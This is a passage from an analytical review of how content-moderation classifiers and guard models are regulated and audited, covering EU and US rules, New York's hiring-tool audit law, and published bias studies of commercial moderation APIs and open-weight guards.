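Agarwal and colleagues nevertheless find a use for reversals to which this objection doesn't apply. Suppose a platform announces that at most 2% of its removals under one policy will be wrong, then makes a million removals and reverses 30,000 after complaints. Even if 10% of those reversals were lenient decisions for users who had broken the rules, the other 27,000 corrected real mistakes. That is 2.7% of all removals, so the platform missed its target. It doesn't matter that complainers are unrepresentative, because users who never complained can only add to the mistakes. However, a low number of reversals, such as 5,000, would not show that the platform had met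 its target.

The test cannot be applied at present, because the DSA requires platforms to report the error rates they achieved but not to commit to one beforehand. Agarwal and colleagues write, "A realised figure cannot be missed, because nothing was promised". They propose that platforms publish a target for each policy area and language where there is enough data. To prevent platforms from choosing targets too loose to miss, they would require each company to publish the figure it already uses for its internal goals and to give a public reason for any change. That would help, but outsiders would still need a way to find out what the internal figure was.

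Article 37 requires the very large platforms to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. They must give the auditor access to relevant data and premises, and they later publish the report. Because the platform chooses and pays the auditor, these are second-party audits with legal safeguards in the terms used here, although *Addressing the regulatory gap* describes the auditors as independent third parties.

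These auditors have far better access than a researcher with an API key, but *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) found inconsistent methods and little technical depth in the first published audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, from late 2024. The study covered the duties on recommender systems, targeted advertising and the protection of minors, so its findings bear only indirectly on moderation classifiers. The audit firms had followed a general standard for assurance work whose techniques come from financial auditing: inspecting documents, watching staff carry out a procedure, interviewing managers, getting confirmation from outsiders and repeating a procedure independently.

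An auditor could test a classifier properly by drawing a random sample of posts, having people label them, running them through the filter and counting the errors. But an auditor could also read the company's description of how it reviews its filter's errors, interview the manager in charge and conclude that the control exists. The rules seem to permit either approach, because they require only in general terms that evidence be relevant, sufficient and reliable. The Commission judges the rest case by case. Solarova and colleagues also warn that auditors who rely on a platform's own explanations may be checking one error against another. They cite research in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything.

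Their remedy is to have auditors simulate users and record how the system responds, which is close to what academics already do with moderation APIs. An auditor with a legal right of access could also test the classifier directly at several thresholds.

Article 40 lets approved researchers request internal data from the very large platforms to study systemic risks, such as effects on freedom of expression. A national regulator vets the researchers and passes on the request. A rule that took effect in October 2025 set out the procedure. In principle, researchers could get data that black-box tests lack, including a sample of real traffic with the filter's scores attached. But the platform can ask the regulator to change a request if it doesn't have the data, or if disclosure would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. A company could make the security or trade secrets argument about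 almost any detail of a filter that people are trying to evade.

### When the platform buys its classifier

That last exception matters for gatekeeper models because platforms may rent their filters from other companies. Such a platform has the scores it received and the decisions it made, but not the training data, the weights or the results of the supplier's internal tests. If a researcher requested those under Article 40, the platform could truthfully reply that it doesn't have them.

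The other articles have the same effect because they also bind the intermediary service. Suppose ten forums use one moderation API. Each forum that is large enough must publish an indicator of accuracy, measured at its own threshold and on its own traffic, and give its users reasons for its moderation decisions. The API's provider owes those users neither, because it only supplies scores. Nobody has to publish the shared model's error rate, although that figure would reveal a mistake common to all ten forums.

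The gap is partial. When the Commission investigates a very large platform, Article 67 allows it to demand information from any business that may reasonably know about the suspected infringement, which could include a supplier. A platform can also require test results in its contract with a supplier. The very large platforms have the bargaining power to do this, but they mostly build their own classifiers. The businesses that depend most on a supplier's filter are smaller, and they have no yearly audit and little influence over Microsoft or OpenAI.

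Many uses of gatekeeper models probably fall outside the DSA. The law's definition of content moderation covers content that users provide to an intermediary service. A company that uses a chatbot to quote prices for its own products is selling those products, not hosting users' posts. The buyer of the detection tube would therefore have had no right to a statement of reasons, even if both buyer and seller had been in the EU.

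The EU's AI Act regulates those who make AI systems as well as those who use them, but its strictest general duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists the uses that count as high-risk, which include hiring, education, credit scoring and border control but not content moderation. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for the listed uses, which wouldn't affect an ordinary content filter.

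The EU AI Act could matter for a guard model built into another system. If a company builds one into a hiring system, Article 25 requires the maker of the hiring system and the supplier of the guard model to agree in writing on what information and technical access the supplier will provide. This is the closest European law comes to directly requiring the supplier of a gatekeeper model to cooperate. The requirement exempts suppliers who publish components under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

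A guard may not count as a general-purpose model under the Act, which defines such a model by its "significant generality" and its ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 add a rough test: the model should have taken more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train and be able to generate text, speech, images or video. Under the guidelines, a large model with only a narrow range of abilities doesn't qualify. A guard that writes "safe" or "unsafe" and a category code looks narrow, even though its makers started from a general model. A company that retrains someone else's general model becomes responsible for the result as a new model only if the retraining used more than about a third of the original computing power, and training a guard normally takes far less. There is a stronger case that gpt-oss-safeguard qualifies, because it reads arbitrary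 policies and writes out its reasoning, but no regulator appears to have ruled on it.

If a guard did qualify, its provider would have to provide technical documentation to the authorities and to the businesses that build on the model. Open-weight models are exempt from most of these duties unless they pose a systemic risk. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

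European law covers classifiers more clearly when they are safeguards for a general-purpose AI model. The Commission's code of practice for such models, which companies may sign to show that they comply with the law, has a chapter on safety and security for the most powerful ones. The chapter lists input and output filtering as a possible safeguard, and it calls for safeguards that withstand deliberate attack and, in many cases, for independent outside evaluators. It therefore covers a classifier that stops a frontier model from helping with biological weapons, as part of the case that the model is safe, but not a hate-speech filter that the same company rents to forums. Meta, which makes Llama Guard, declined to sign the code.

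### American commitments

The United States has no federal equivalent of these laws, but it has a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's company, which some reports call xAI and others SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control for frontier models. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, including risks from cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. An internal team should check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator should assess them independently, and a committee of independent board members should oversee the whole arrangement.

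The accord originally had no dates. The companies have since agreed to hire their outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. They have set no date by which the auditors must finish, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract.

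None of the four layers mentions classifiers by name. A filter that blocks requests about chemical weapons would seem to count as a control on a frontier model, so an auditor could reasonably test it. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. That is a weak standard for a filter, because one that blocks every mention of a nerve agent may be working as intended while also blocking toxicologists' questions. An auditor who checked only for missed attacks would not count these refusals.

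The accord concerns frontier models, so it most likely doesn't cover moderation APIs for ordinary content. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the companies that sell such filters, also didn't sign it. The accord is voluntary, and a company that ignores it risks only embarrassment. Mascellino writes that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

It isn't clear how much the public will learn from these audits either. In August 2026 the administration declined to publish the framework it uses to evaluate new models with their developers, even though two months earlier the government had used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market until the company strengthened their security. Fortune (2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such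 an important technology. An audit that only the company, its board and perhaps the government can read may well improve a classifier, but it gives outsiders nothing to check.

Some states require more disclosure than the federal government does. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework. The framework must explain how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and whether its safeguards against those risks work, but the law doesn't require the developer to hire any third parties. To count as catastrophic, a risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. The requirement therefore covers classifiers that guard against biological weapons but not toxicity filters. The future of such laws is uncertain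 because in December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to look for state AI laws that conflict with national policy and challenge them in court.

### What happened when New York made audits compulsory

None of these regimes has yet produced a body of mandatory classifier audits that anyone could evaluate. New York City has a similar requirement for employment tools. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, forbids employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates.

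For each sex and each racial or ethnic group, and for combinations of the two, the auditor calculates the share of candidates that the tool selects or scores highly. The auditor then divides each share by that of the group with the highest share to get the impact ratio. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can use a tool with a very low one as long as it publishes the result.

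In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Fewer than 1 in 20 of the employers had a published audit, in a city where many large companies use software to sort applications.

The low count doesn't prove that the other 373 employers broke the law. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. An employer that gives a recruiter the final say can conclude that it is exempt and post nothing. Outsiders can't distinguish that employer from one that uses no such tool or one that is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because the absence of a report can't be interpreted.

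Official enforcement did little to clear this up. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city agency responsible for the law. The agency had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

A similar law for gatekeeper models could fail in the same way. If it covered only filters that "replace human judgement", a platform could have a moderator glance at each batch of blocked posts and claim an exemption. A better law would require every deployer above a certain size to publicly list the gatekeeper models it uses, including those it considers exempt, so that publishing nothing would at least be a violation.

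The measure would also need to change. An impact ratio compares how often a tool selects people from each group, regardless of whether the selections were correct. The equivalent for a filter would be the share of each group's posts that it blocks. If one group posted more threats than another, a perfect filter would look biased by this measure. A filter that wrongly blocked one group's harmless posts and missed the other group's threats could look fair, because it could still block both groups at the same rate. Auditors need false positive and miss rates by group, which means paying people to label the posts.

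New York's provision for shared audits is worth copying, though. The law puts the duty on the employer, much as the DSA puts it on the platform, but the city's rules let employers that use the same tool rely on one audit that pools their data, under certain conditions. This gives the tool's vendor a reason to commission the audit itself and offer the results to all its customers. A platform law with the same provision could bring the provider of a moderation API into the process without regulating it directly, because its customers would need the audit to comply with the law, and a provider that refused to supply one would lose business to a provider that did.

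## Bias audits of commercial moderation services

Companies don't have to publish their moderation APIs' error rates by social group, so outsiders have measured them by submitting sentences and comparing the scores. The idea began at Google, where Dixon and colleagues found in 2018 that a toxicity classifier could rate a harmless sentence as toxic because it contained a word such as "gay". They built 77,000 sentences from templates to measure the effect. A year later, Sap and colleagues studied more than 100,000 tweets that people had labelled. They found, as Vanian (2019) reports in *Google’s Hate Speech Detection A.I. Has a Racial Bias Problem*, that the labellers often called African-American English offensive. A classifier trained on those labels did the same, and so did Perspective. Labellers who knew that the writers were Black called the tweets offensive less often.

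In 2021 Röttger and colleagues published *HateCheck*, a set of short tests that each check one ability, such as telling a slur from a condemnation that quotes it. Perspective did better than the freely available classifiers they tested, but it still made errors on counter-speech (replies that challenge hate), negation, and slurs that the targeted group has reclaimed. Unlike the freely available classifiers, Perspective showed no systematic bias against particular groups, but the tests did not cover dialect or veiled hate.

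### Error rates by group

Hartmann and colleagues found that five services disclose little, and they also ran the same tests on all five. They sent more than five million queries, all in English, between March and August 2024. They ran the first two of their three experiments in spring and again in early summer, and got consistent results.

The first experiment compares each service's verdicts with existing human labels. Civil Comments contains long reader comments and HateXplain contains short posts, and the hate in both is mostly explicit. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) contains real posts that imply a stereotype. ToxiGen contains largely machine-written text that demeans groups without slurs. Each cell below gives the false positive rate, then the miss rate, in percent.

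| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5 / 8.1 | 44.2 / 20.0 | 12.9 / 25.1 | 7.2 / 51.9 |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4 / 1.8 | 76.8 / 4.0 | 50.3 / 22.4 | 39.1 / 35.5 |
| Azure Content Moderator | 20.4 / 28.1 | 61.2 / 10.3 | 32.0 / 42.0 | 16.4 / 63.9 |
| OpenAI | 17.1 / 25.6 | 41.1 / 8.9 | 9.0 / 53.4 | 5.6 / 33.2 |
| Perspective | 3.3 / 20.9 | 42.3 / 20.6 | 21.8 / 55.0 | 1.2 / 75.4 |

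Perspective missed three quarters of the veiled hate in ToxiGen but wrongly flagged almost nothing. On Civil Comments, Google missed only 1.8% of the hateful comments but flagged 58.4% of the harmless ones. A lower threshold would let Perspective catch much more, because it scores a random hateful ToxiGen sentence above a random harmless one 82.9% of the time. Google's figure on HateXplain is 52.2%, barely better than chance. Hartmann and colleagues urge Google to recalibrate its service, but changing the threshold cannot fix scores that hardly separate hateful text from harmless text.

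OpenAI's 33.2% miss rate on ToxiGen, the lowest in that column, is probably a misprint. When half the items are hateful, accuracy equals 100% minus the average of the two error rates. The other four services' ToxiGen figures are consistent with this, but OpenAI's error rates would give an accuracy of 80.6%, and the paper reports 70.3%. A miss rate of about 54% would match the reported accuracy.

Jigsaw, which develops Perspective, also published the Civil Comments dataset. On that dataset, Perspective ranks a random hateful comment above a random harmless one 97.2% of the time, in line with the 0.97 to 0.99 reported on Jigsaw's model cards. Jigsaw's figures were accurate for text like its own, but on the other three datasets the rate falls to between 70% and 83%.

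Hartmann and colleagues next repeated the comparison for sentences about each of eight groups. They took 400 sentences about Jewish people from ToxiGen, half of them hateful, and Google flagged 385, including at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. Across services, they found that many of the wrongful flags were on harmless text about Black and LGBTQ people, while hate against disabled people often went unflagged.

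However, the group a service treats worst can depend on the test set. OpenAI's scores separated hateful from harmless text about LGBTQ people less well than for any other group on Civil Comments (72%), but better than for any other group on HateXplain (95%). Some samples are also small. Civil Comments had 130 comments about Latino people, 65 of them harmless, too few to tell an error rate of 10% from one of 20%.

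### Swapping one word

Comparing groups this way assumes that the labels are right and that the sentences about each group are equally hard to classify. The second experiment avoids both assumptions. Hartmann and colleagues drew up 34 word pairs, each with a term for a marginalized group and one for a dominant group, such as "Muslim" and "Christian". They put each word of a pair in turn into the same sentence and compared the scores. Dixon's templates yielded 25,738 sentence pairs, and real posts from HateXplain yielded another 9,190.

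The fairness score for a pair is the score of the dominant version minus the score of the marginalized version:

fairness score = s(dominant) − s(marginalized)

Averaged over the services, "Being Christian is fun" scored 0.36 for hatefulness and "Being Muslim is fun" scored 0.42. The fairness score is 0.36 − 0.42 = −0.06, which is negative because the sentence about Muslims scored as more hateful. The sentences differ only in the religion they name, so we can see that something is wrong without deciding what counts as hate speech. Whether a user would notice depends on the filter's threshold. Both sentences pass at 0.5, but at 0.4 the filter blocks only the one about Muslims.

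Most marginalized groups had negative scores, though some of the gaps were small. Bias was strongest overall against LGBTQ people, and every service showed it. Sentences about gay people averaged −0.24, enough to raise a sentence's score from 0.30 to 0.54. Amazon's service had the largest gaps for Muslims and Jews, but these disappeared when the rest of the sentence was hateful. OpenAI's service showed the least bias. Asian and Latino people sometimes fared better than white people. "Being Asian is fun" scored 0.21, compared with 0.33 for "Being White is fun", and terms for Latino people often scored lower than their white counterparts. Hartmann and colleagues suspect that the training data had too few hateful examples about these two groups, which would also explain why the services miss hate against them.

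Some of the swaps change more than one thing. The list pairs "arabic" with "christian" and "trans" with "straight", which aren't opposites, and "latinas" with "white women", which adds a word. Disabled people don't appear in the templates, and HateXplain supplied only 31 sentences about them, so the experiment provides no useful evidence about bias against them. The real posts are also a poor source of harmless sentences, since people had labelled 85% of them as hate speech.

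In one experiment, Google's service had very high false positive rates on text about Muslims, but in the other, replacing "Muslim" with "Christian" made little difference to its scores. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that other words in the texts about Muslims, such as "Islam", may have caused the false positives. If so, a filter could pass a word-swap test and still block one group's ordinary conversation much more often than another's.

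### Which words drive the score

The third experiment measures how much each word contributes to a sentence's score. Using a technique called SHAP, the auditor hides different combinations of words, records how the score changes, and credits each word with its average effect. SHAP needs no access to the model's weights, but a 20-word sentence has about a million combinations, so the auditor tries only a sample. Hartmann and colleagues applied it only to the ToxiGen and HateXplain sentences that the services misclassified. That still took more than a million queries and, because of limits on queries per second, two weeks of continuous requests to Perspective and to Microsoft's service.

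Words such as "gay", "jews" and "muslim" caused harmless sentences to be flagged. Of the 50 words that contributed most to Google's false positives, 26 named an identity. Words such as "lucky", "brave" and "health" led to false negatives by lowering the scores of sentences that insulted a group in polite language.

Two of the researchers then read 928 false positives and 1,086 misses and sorted them by type. Neutral sentences that mentioned a group made up 27% of Microsoft's false positives and 20% of Amazon's, but only 6% of Perspective's. More than a third of Google's were plain descriptions of a hateful event or opinion. Dialect accounted for 5% to 7% of false positives at every service except Google's, five years after Sap and colleagues had raised the problem. Veiled hate made up 19% to 28% of the misses.

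Three of the five services have changed since they were audited or soon will. OpenAI has replaced its text-only moderation model, Microsoft is retiring Azure Content Moderator in favour of a newer product, and Perspective closes at the end of 2026. A business choosing a filter today can't rely on the table above for that filter's error rates.

### The same sentence in seven systems

In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) compared OpenAI's newer model with Mistral's moderation endpoint, Perspective, and four general-purpose language models prompted to rate each sentence: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. A program generated the test sentences. For the hateful ones, it combined "all" or "some" with one of 125 groups and a hostile phrase, and usually added a call for exclusion or violence. This produced 958,500 hateful sentences, the same 7,668 for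 every group. Positive and neutral sentences brought the total to about 1.3 million.

Mistral's endpoint gave the hateful sentences an average score of 0.943, and Perspective gave them 0.514. Attacks on sexual orientation, race and gender received the highest and most consistent scores across systems. Scores varied most for groups that anti-discrimination law usually doesn't protect. For "woke people", for example, the average ranged from 0.417 at OpenAI to 0.943 at Mistral.

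Different scores don't necessarily lead to different verdicts, which weakens the main finding. Neither OpenAI nor Mistral explains its threshold, so Fasching and Lelkes used the pattern of flags to infer thresholds of about 0.40 for OpenAI and 0.629 for Mistral. OpenAI would therefore flag a sentence that scores 0.5, but Mistral wouldn't. Attacks on Christians averaged 0.814 at OpenAI and 0.970 at Mistral, both far above the thresholds, so most of the verdicts were probably the same. For "woke people", OpenAI's average is almost exactly at its threshold, so the two endpoints must often have disagreed.

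Fasching and Lelkes also found that the point at which each general-purpose model switches from "not hate" to "hate" varied with the group targeted. For the worst slurs, it was close to zero in Claude and GPT-4o. They read this as a possible sign of bias. But an estimate near zero may mean only that the model flags nearly every sentence containing such a slur, which leaves hardly any unflagged sentences from which to locate a switching point.

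The scores for positive sentences showed a difference in policy. Most systems gave these sentences average scores below 0.02, while Mistral's endpoint and Perspective averaged about 0.1. Mistral's endpoint scored praise for white nationalists above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored it 0.02. Fasching and Lelkes discuss this under false positives, but many platforms forbid praise for such groups and would want it flagged. When a sentence praised Black people but used a racial slur for them, Claude's scores were between 0.855 and 0.998 and OpenAI's between 0.018 and 0.142. OpenAI's scores would better suit a platform where people reclaim slurs, and Claude's would better suit one where strangers use them as insults.

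### Two meanings of "fair"

OpenAI's service does well in both of these studies, but *Watching the AI Watchdogs* (Achara and Chhabra, 2025) ranks it worst and Google's best. The study covered an older OpenAI model, text-moderation-007, along with Perspective, Google's Natural Language API and a service from Clarifai.

The difference comes mostly from the measure. Achara and Chhabra used demographic parity, the gap in how often a service flags comments about one group versus another. For OpenAI the gap was 13.2 percentage points for sexual orientation, 7.4 for gender, 5.1 for ethnicity and 3.3 for disability. For Google it was close to zero. Like New York's impact ratio for hiring tools, this measure does not depend on whether the flags were correct, so even a perfect filter will show a gap if comments about one group are more often abusive.

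A filter that flags everything has no gap between groups, and Google's comes closest to flagging everything. A coin-flipping classifier has no gap either, and Achara and Chhabra use one as their standard of perfect fairness. They note that Google's service flagged far more than the others and that its 16 categories don't all concern safety. To make the comparison more even, they also looked only at comments that a separate classifier had rated as negative towards the group, and the ranking stayed the same. The second comparison is better, but a comment can be negative without breaking any rule. This evidence gives a deployer no reason to prefer Google's filter to OpenAI's.

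Their other experiments are more convincing. They had counted a comment as unsafe if any of its scores reached 0.5. Raising that threshold to 0.7, the minimum Jigsaw recommends for Perspective, made Perspective look fairer and Google less fair. The results also changed when comments mentioned both gender and ethnicity. In those comments, OpenAI's gap between ethnic groups doubled, from 5.1 points to 10.4, while its gender gap halved.

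Achara and Chhabra also checked whether the services give the same verdict when a comment's wording changes but its meaning doesn't. Translating one sentence of a comment through German changed OpenAI's results by about 5%. Having a language model rewrite the whole comment changed them by 20% to 32%, depending on the data, mostly from unsafe to safe. The other services' results changed less, and Clarifai's generally changed the least. The larger figures probably overstate the problem. The researchers judged that 35 of the 300 rewritten comments they read had become harmless, and in others the rewriting had removed the rudeness that a toxicity filter is meant to detect. For example, one rewrite changed "He looks like a slob" to say that he looks unkempt, and a filter may be right to treat those two sentences differently.

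### German

The audits so far used only English. The non-profit organisation AlgorithmWatch found early signs of problems in other languages when it ran 198 phrases through Perspective in English, French and German. Its *Automated moderation tool from Google* reports that a harmless remark ending "This is my story, as a gay man" scored 30% in English, 5% in French and 71% in German.

Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023) showed in *Toxic Bias* that the problem went far beyond identity words. They scored about 2.7 million tweets from 11 European countries in September 2022. The median score was 0.075 in German-speaking countries and 0.023 in the others. To test whether people were ruder in German, they machine-translated German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English and scored both versions. The median was 0.132 for the originals and 0.012 for the translations.

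Nogara and colleagues checked whether machine translation itself might soften insults. When they translated Italian tweets into English, the scores barely changed. When they translated Italian tweets into both German and English, the German versions again scored higher. Summaries of Wikipedia articles, which are rarely abusive, showed the same pattern. Translation is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gap.

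With a threshold of 0.7, a platform would remove ten times more of the German tweets than of their English translations. Few tweets score that high in either language, so the number of people affected would be less dramatic than the multiple. Across all the thresholds tested, the median excess was about 430%.

Nogara and colleagues could not find the cause. Neither umlauts nor particular words explained it. Their best clue is that ten values, each repeated to eight decimal places, made up more than 10% of the scores Perspective returned for German tweets, while scores in other languages were spread smoothly. That looks like a fault inside the model, which somebody with access to its weights could probably have traced. With only black-box access, the researchers could prove that the fault existed and measure it, but could not explain or repair it.

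### The API and the website

An audit run through an API may not reflect what most consumers see, because they use a website or an app, which the provider may filter differently. In *Dual Standards* (2026), Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues tested this with 100 sensitive prompts about religion, politics, sexuality, hate and crime. In October 2025 they gave each prompt to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, once through the API and once through the public website, and asked several judges which answer was more "moderated", meaning more restricted or hedged. The test covers the whole chatbot, so it can't separate the effect of a filter from the model's own tendency to restrict or hedge its answers.

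They conclude that the websites are consistently stricter, but this is less certain given the number of prompts on which each judge found one channel stricter than the other.

| Judge | Gemini: website stricter | Gemini: API stricter | ChatGPT: website stricter | ChatGPT: API stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

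The human raters saw almost no difference between the website and the API. GPT-4o's 18-to-9 split for Gemini is suggestive, but a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in eight if both channels were equally strict. Only Claude's counts are too uneven to attribute to chance, but Claude agreed with the human verdicts on ChatGPT's answers just 14% of the time. Lipphardt and colleagues also ran a classifier that rated each answer separately. It labelled 86% of ChatGPT's website answers and 26% of its API answers as moderated, which supports their conclusion. For Gemini it found the reverse, with 78% moderated on the website and 89% through the API.

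Chatbots also give different answers to the same prompt on different occasions. The researchers collected one answer per prompt from each channel, so they couldn't measure how much answers from the same channel vary. The evidence so far doesn't settle whether the API and the product people use behave differently, but anyone who audits an API should ask this before drawing conclusions about the product.

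### Labels, thresholds and real traffic

None of these researchers needed a provider's permission, and most of the tests are cheap. Perspective is free but accepts only one query a second, so an auditor could test the 2,280 or so posts needed to tell a false positive rate of 2% from one of 4% in less than 40 minutes. Microsoft charged 40 cents for 1,000 calls. Finding out which words cause the errors takes far more queries, and *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) is one attempt to do fairness audits with fewer. Anyone can repeat a black-box audit with the same sentences for as long as the service exists.

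Unreliable labels are a bigger problem than cost. When Hartmann and colleagues' two readers reviewed the apparent false positives, they judged that 13% of Perspective's and 10% of OpenAI's were hateful after all, and they couldn't decide about another 11% and 13%, respectively. Roughly a quarter of these two services' apparent false positives were therefore doubtful. The readers also judged that 7% to 12% of the apparent false negatives, depending on the service, weren't hateful. These problems remained even though the researchers had tried to keep only sentences on which at least three annotators agreed.

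Agreement also depends on who rates the comments. In the data behind *Whose Judgments Count?*, women, men and white respondents each rated nearly all of the comments, but Black respondents rated fewer than half. A comment in African-American English can therefore get a unanimous label without any Black person having read it. An auditor who relies on that label will mark a filter as correct when it repeats the labellers' mistake, so the audit will tend to understate bias against dialect. Word swaps avoid this problem, which makes them the most trustworthy part of Hartmann and colleagues' study, though they can test only for bias triggered by a single word.

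The auditor also has to guess the score above which a platform flags a post. Hartmann and colleagues counted scores above 0.5 as hateful. A forum that sets Perspective's threshold at 0.85 would wrongly flag fewer harmless posts than their table suggests, but would miss more than the 75.4% of veiled hate that Perspective missed at 0.5. Bias can also grow or shrink with the threshold, as it did for Perspective and Google when Achara and Chhabra changed it.

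Test sentences differ from real posts in ways that are harder to correct. People rarely post sentences like "Being Muslim is fun", and Fasching and Lelkes built their million sentences from a few hundred phrases, so they provide much less information than a million separate posts would. Hateful posts are also much rarer on real forums than in test sets. If 1 comment in 100 were hateful and Google's service had the same error rates as on Civil Comments, fewer than 2 in every 100 of its flags would be correct. Checking that estimate requires a random sample of real traffic, which outside auditors normally don't have.

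Providers have said little in response. In 2019 Dan Keyserling, then Jigsaw's chief operating officer, told Vanian that the company welcomed the work on dialect and was working with the researchers to improve Perspective. He pointed to model cards and earlier work that had reduced bias against words such as "gay" and "black". He didn't say where the people who labelled Perspective's training data came from, or whether Jigsaw would give them more context about the writers, as the researchers had suggested. Google didn't answer AlgorithmWatch's detailed questions. The later studies mention no reply or correction from any provider.

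## Tests of guard models with downloadable weights

Researchers can test a downloaded guard model as often as they like, and they have mostly used this access to test more guards on more text. Their results often conflict, frequently because of the tests themselves rather than the guards.

### Reclaimed slurs

Perspective had trouble with slurs that the targeted group has reclaimed. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested whether the models likely to replace it handle these slurs better. They used 300 English posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word for gay men and the b-word for women. At least five members of the targeted group had judged each post. Chance and Chang counted a post as reclaimed if the majority saw pride or solidarity in the slur, and as derogatory otherwise. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed.

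The study compared three open-weight guards (WildGuard, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3) with OpenAI's closed moderation model. WildGuard flagged all of the roughly 177 reclaimed posts, so by the rule of three its false positive rate on posts like these is at least 98%. Its accuracy was 37%, which implies it also flagged roughly nine in ten of the derogatory posts. Its decisions seem to have depended on the slur and hardly at all on how the writer used it.

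The other systems did only slightly better. Labelling every post "reclaimed" would have been right 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model beat that, and only after Chance and Chang gave them definitions of the two uses. Agreement with the community's judgement, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from −0.10, which is worse than chance, to 0.30. It was lowest for the n-word, and negative for nearly every system.

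The test was harder for the guards than it looks. The annotators' question began "Suppose the author is in-group", but the guards never got that information, and the same words from a stranger may well be an attack. WildGuard is built to judge requests to a chatbot, and these posts weren't requests. ShieldGemma's written policy names racial slurs as a violation, so it was arguably following its instructions. Nearly half the posts came from DynaHate, a collection written to fool a classifier. But a forum that used WildGuard to screen posts would still get the same errors, and Chance and Chang point out that platforms increasingly reuse guards in this way.

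Chance and Chang had expected specialised training to make the guards worse at reading context, so they compared each moderation model with a general-purpose one. ShieldGemma did better than Gemma 2, Llama Guard 3 practically tied with Llama 3, and GPT-4o did slightly better than OpenAI's moderation model. They conclude that specialised training explains little of how well a model reads context.

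Only the Gemma and Llama pairs help answer that question. WildGuard was paired with a model called WildLlama, but *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) lists WildGuard's base as Mistral-7B. OpenAI's moderation endpoint returns scores and takes no instructions, so it is unclear how it produced the written labels and reasons that Chance and Chang attribute to it. Even in the Gemma and Llama pairs, the general model had to decide whether the slur was reclaimed, while the guard had to decide whether the post broke a policy.

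Chance and Chang also added a sentence to ShieldGemma's policy stating that reclaimed language is not a violation. ShieldGemma's F1 on reclaimed posts rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest gain in the study, but labelling every post "reclaimed" would have scored 0.74. The new sentence lowered the model's estimated probability of a violation by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. For posts containing the n-word, the reductions were almost equal, at 0.15 and 0.13. So the sentence worked largely like a higher threshold for flagging violations, and it would let more real abuse through.

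### How far guards agree with one another

Two guards can give the same verdict on most sentences because both allow nearly everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement. In the invented example below, two guards each flag 100 of 1,000 sentences.

| | Guard B flags | Guard B allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard A flags | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Guard A allows | 60 | 840 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

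The guards agree on 880 sentences, so their observed agreement is 0.88. If each had picked its 100 sentences at random, both would flag 1% of the sentences and both would allow 81%, for an expected agreement of 0.82. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the guards actually fill:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33

To reach a kappa of 0.60, the two guards would have to share 64 of their 100 flags instead of 40.

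In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) calculated kappa for three guards and four filters that AI developers use to remove unwanted text from training data. They ran all seven on sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Two of the guards, Qwen3Guard and the academic model MD-Judge, had a kappa of 0.60 with each other. Llama Guard 3 had a kappa of only 0.30 with Qwen3Guard and 0.34 with MD-Judge, about the level in the example.

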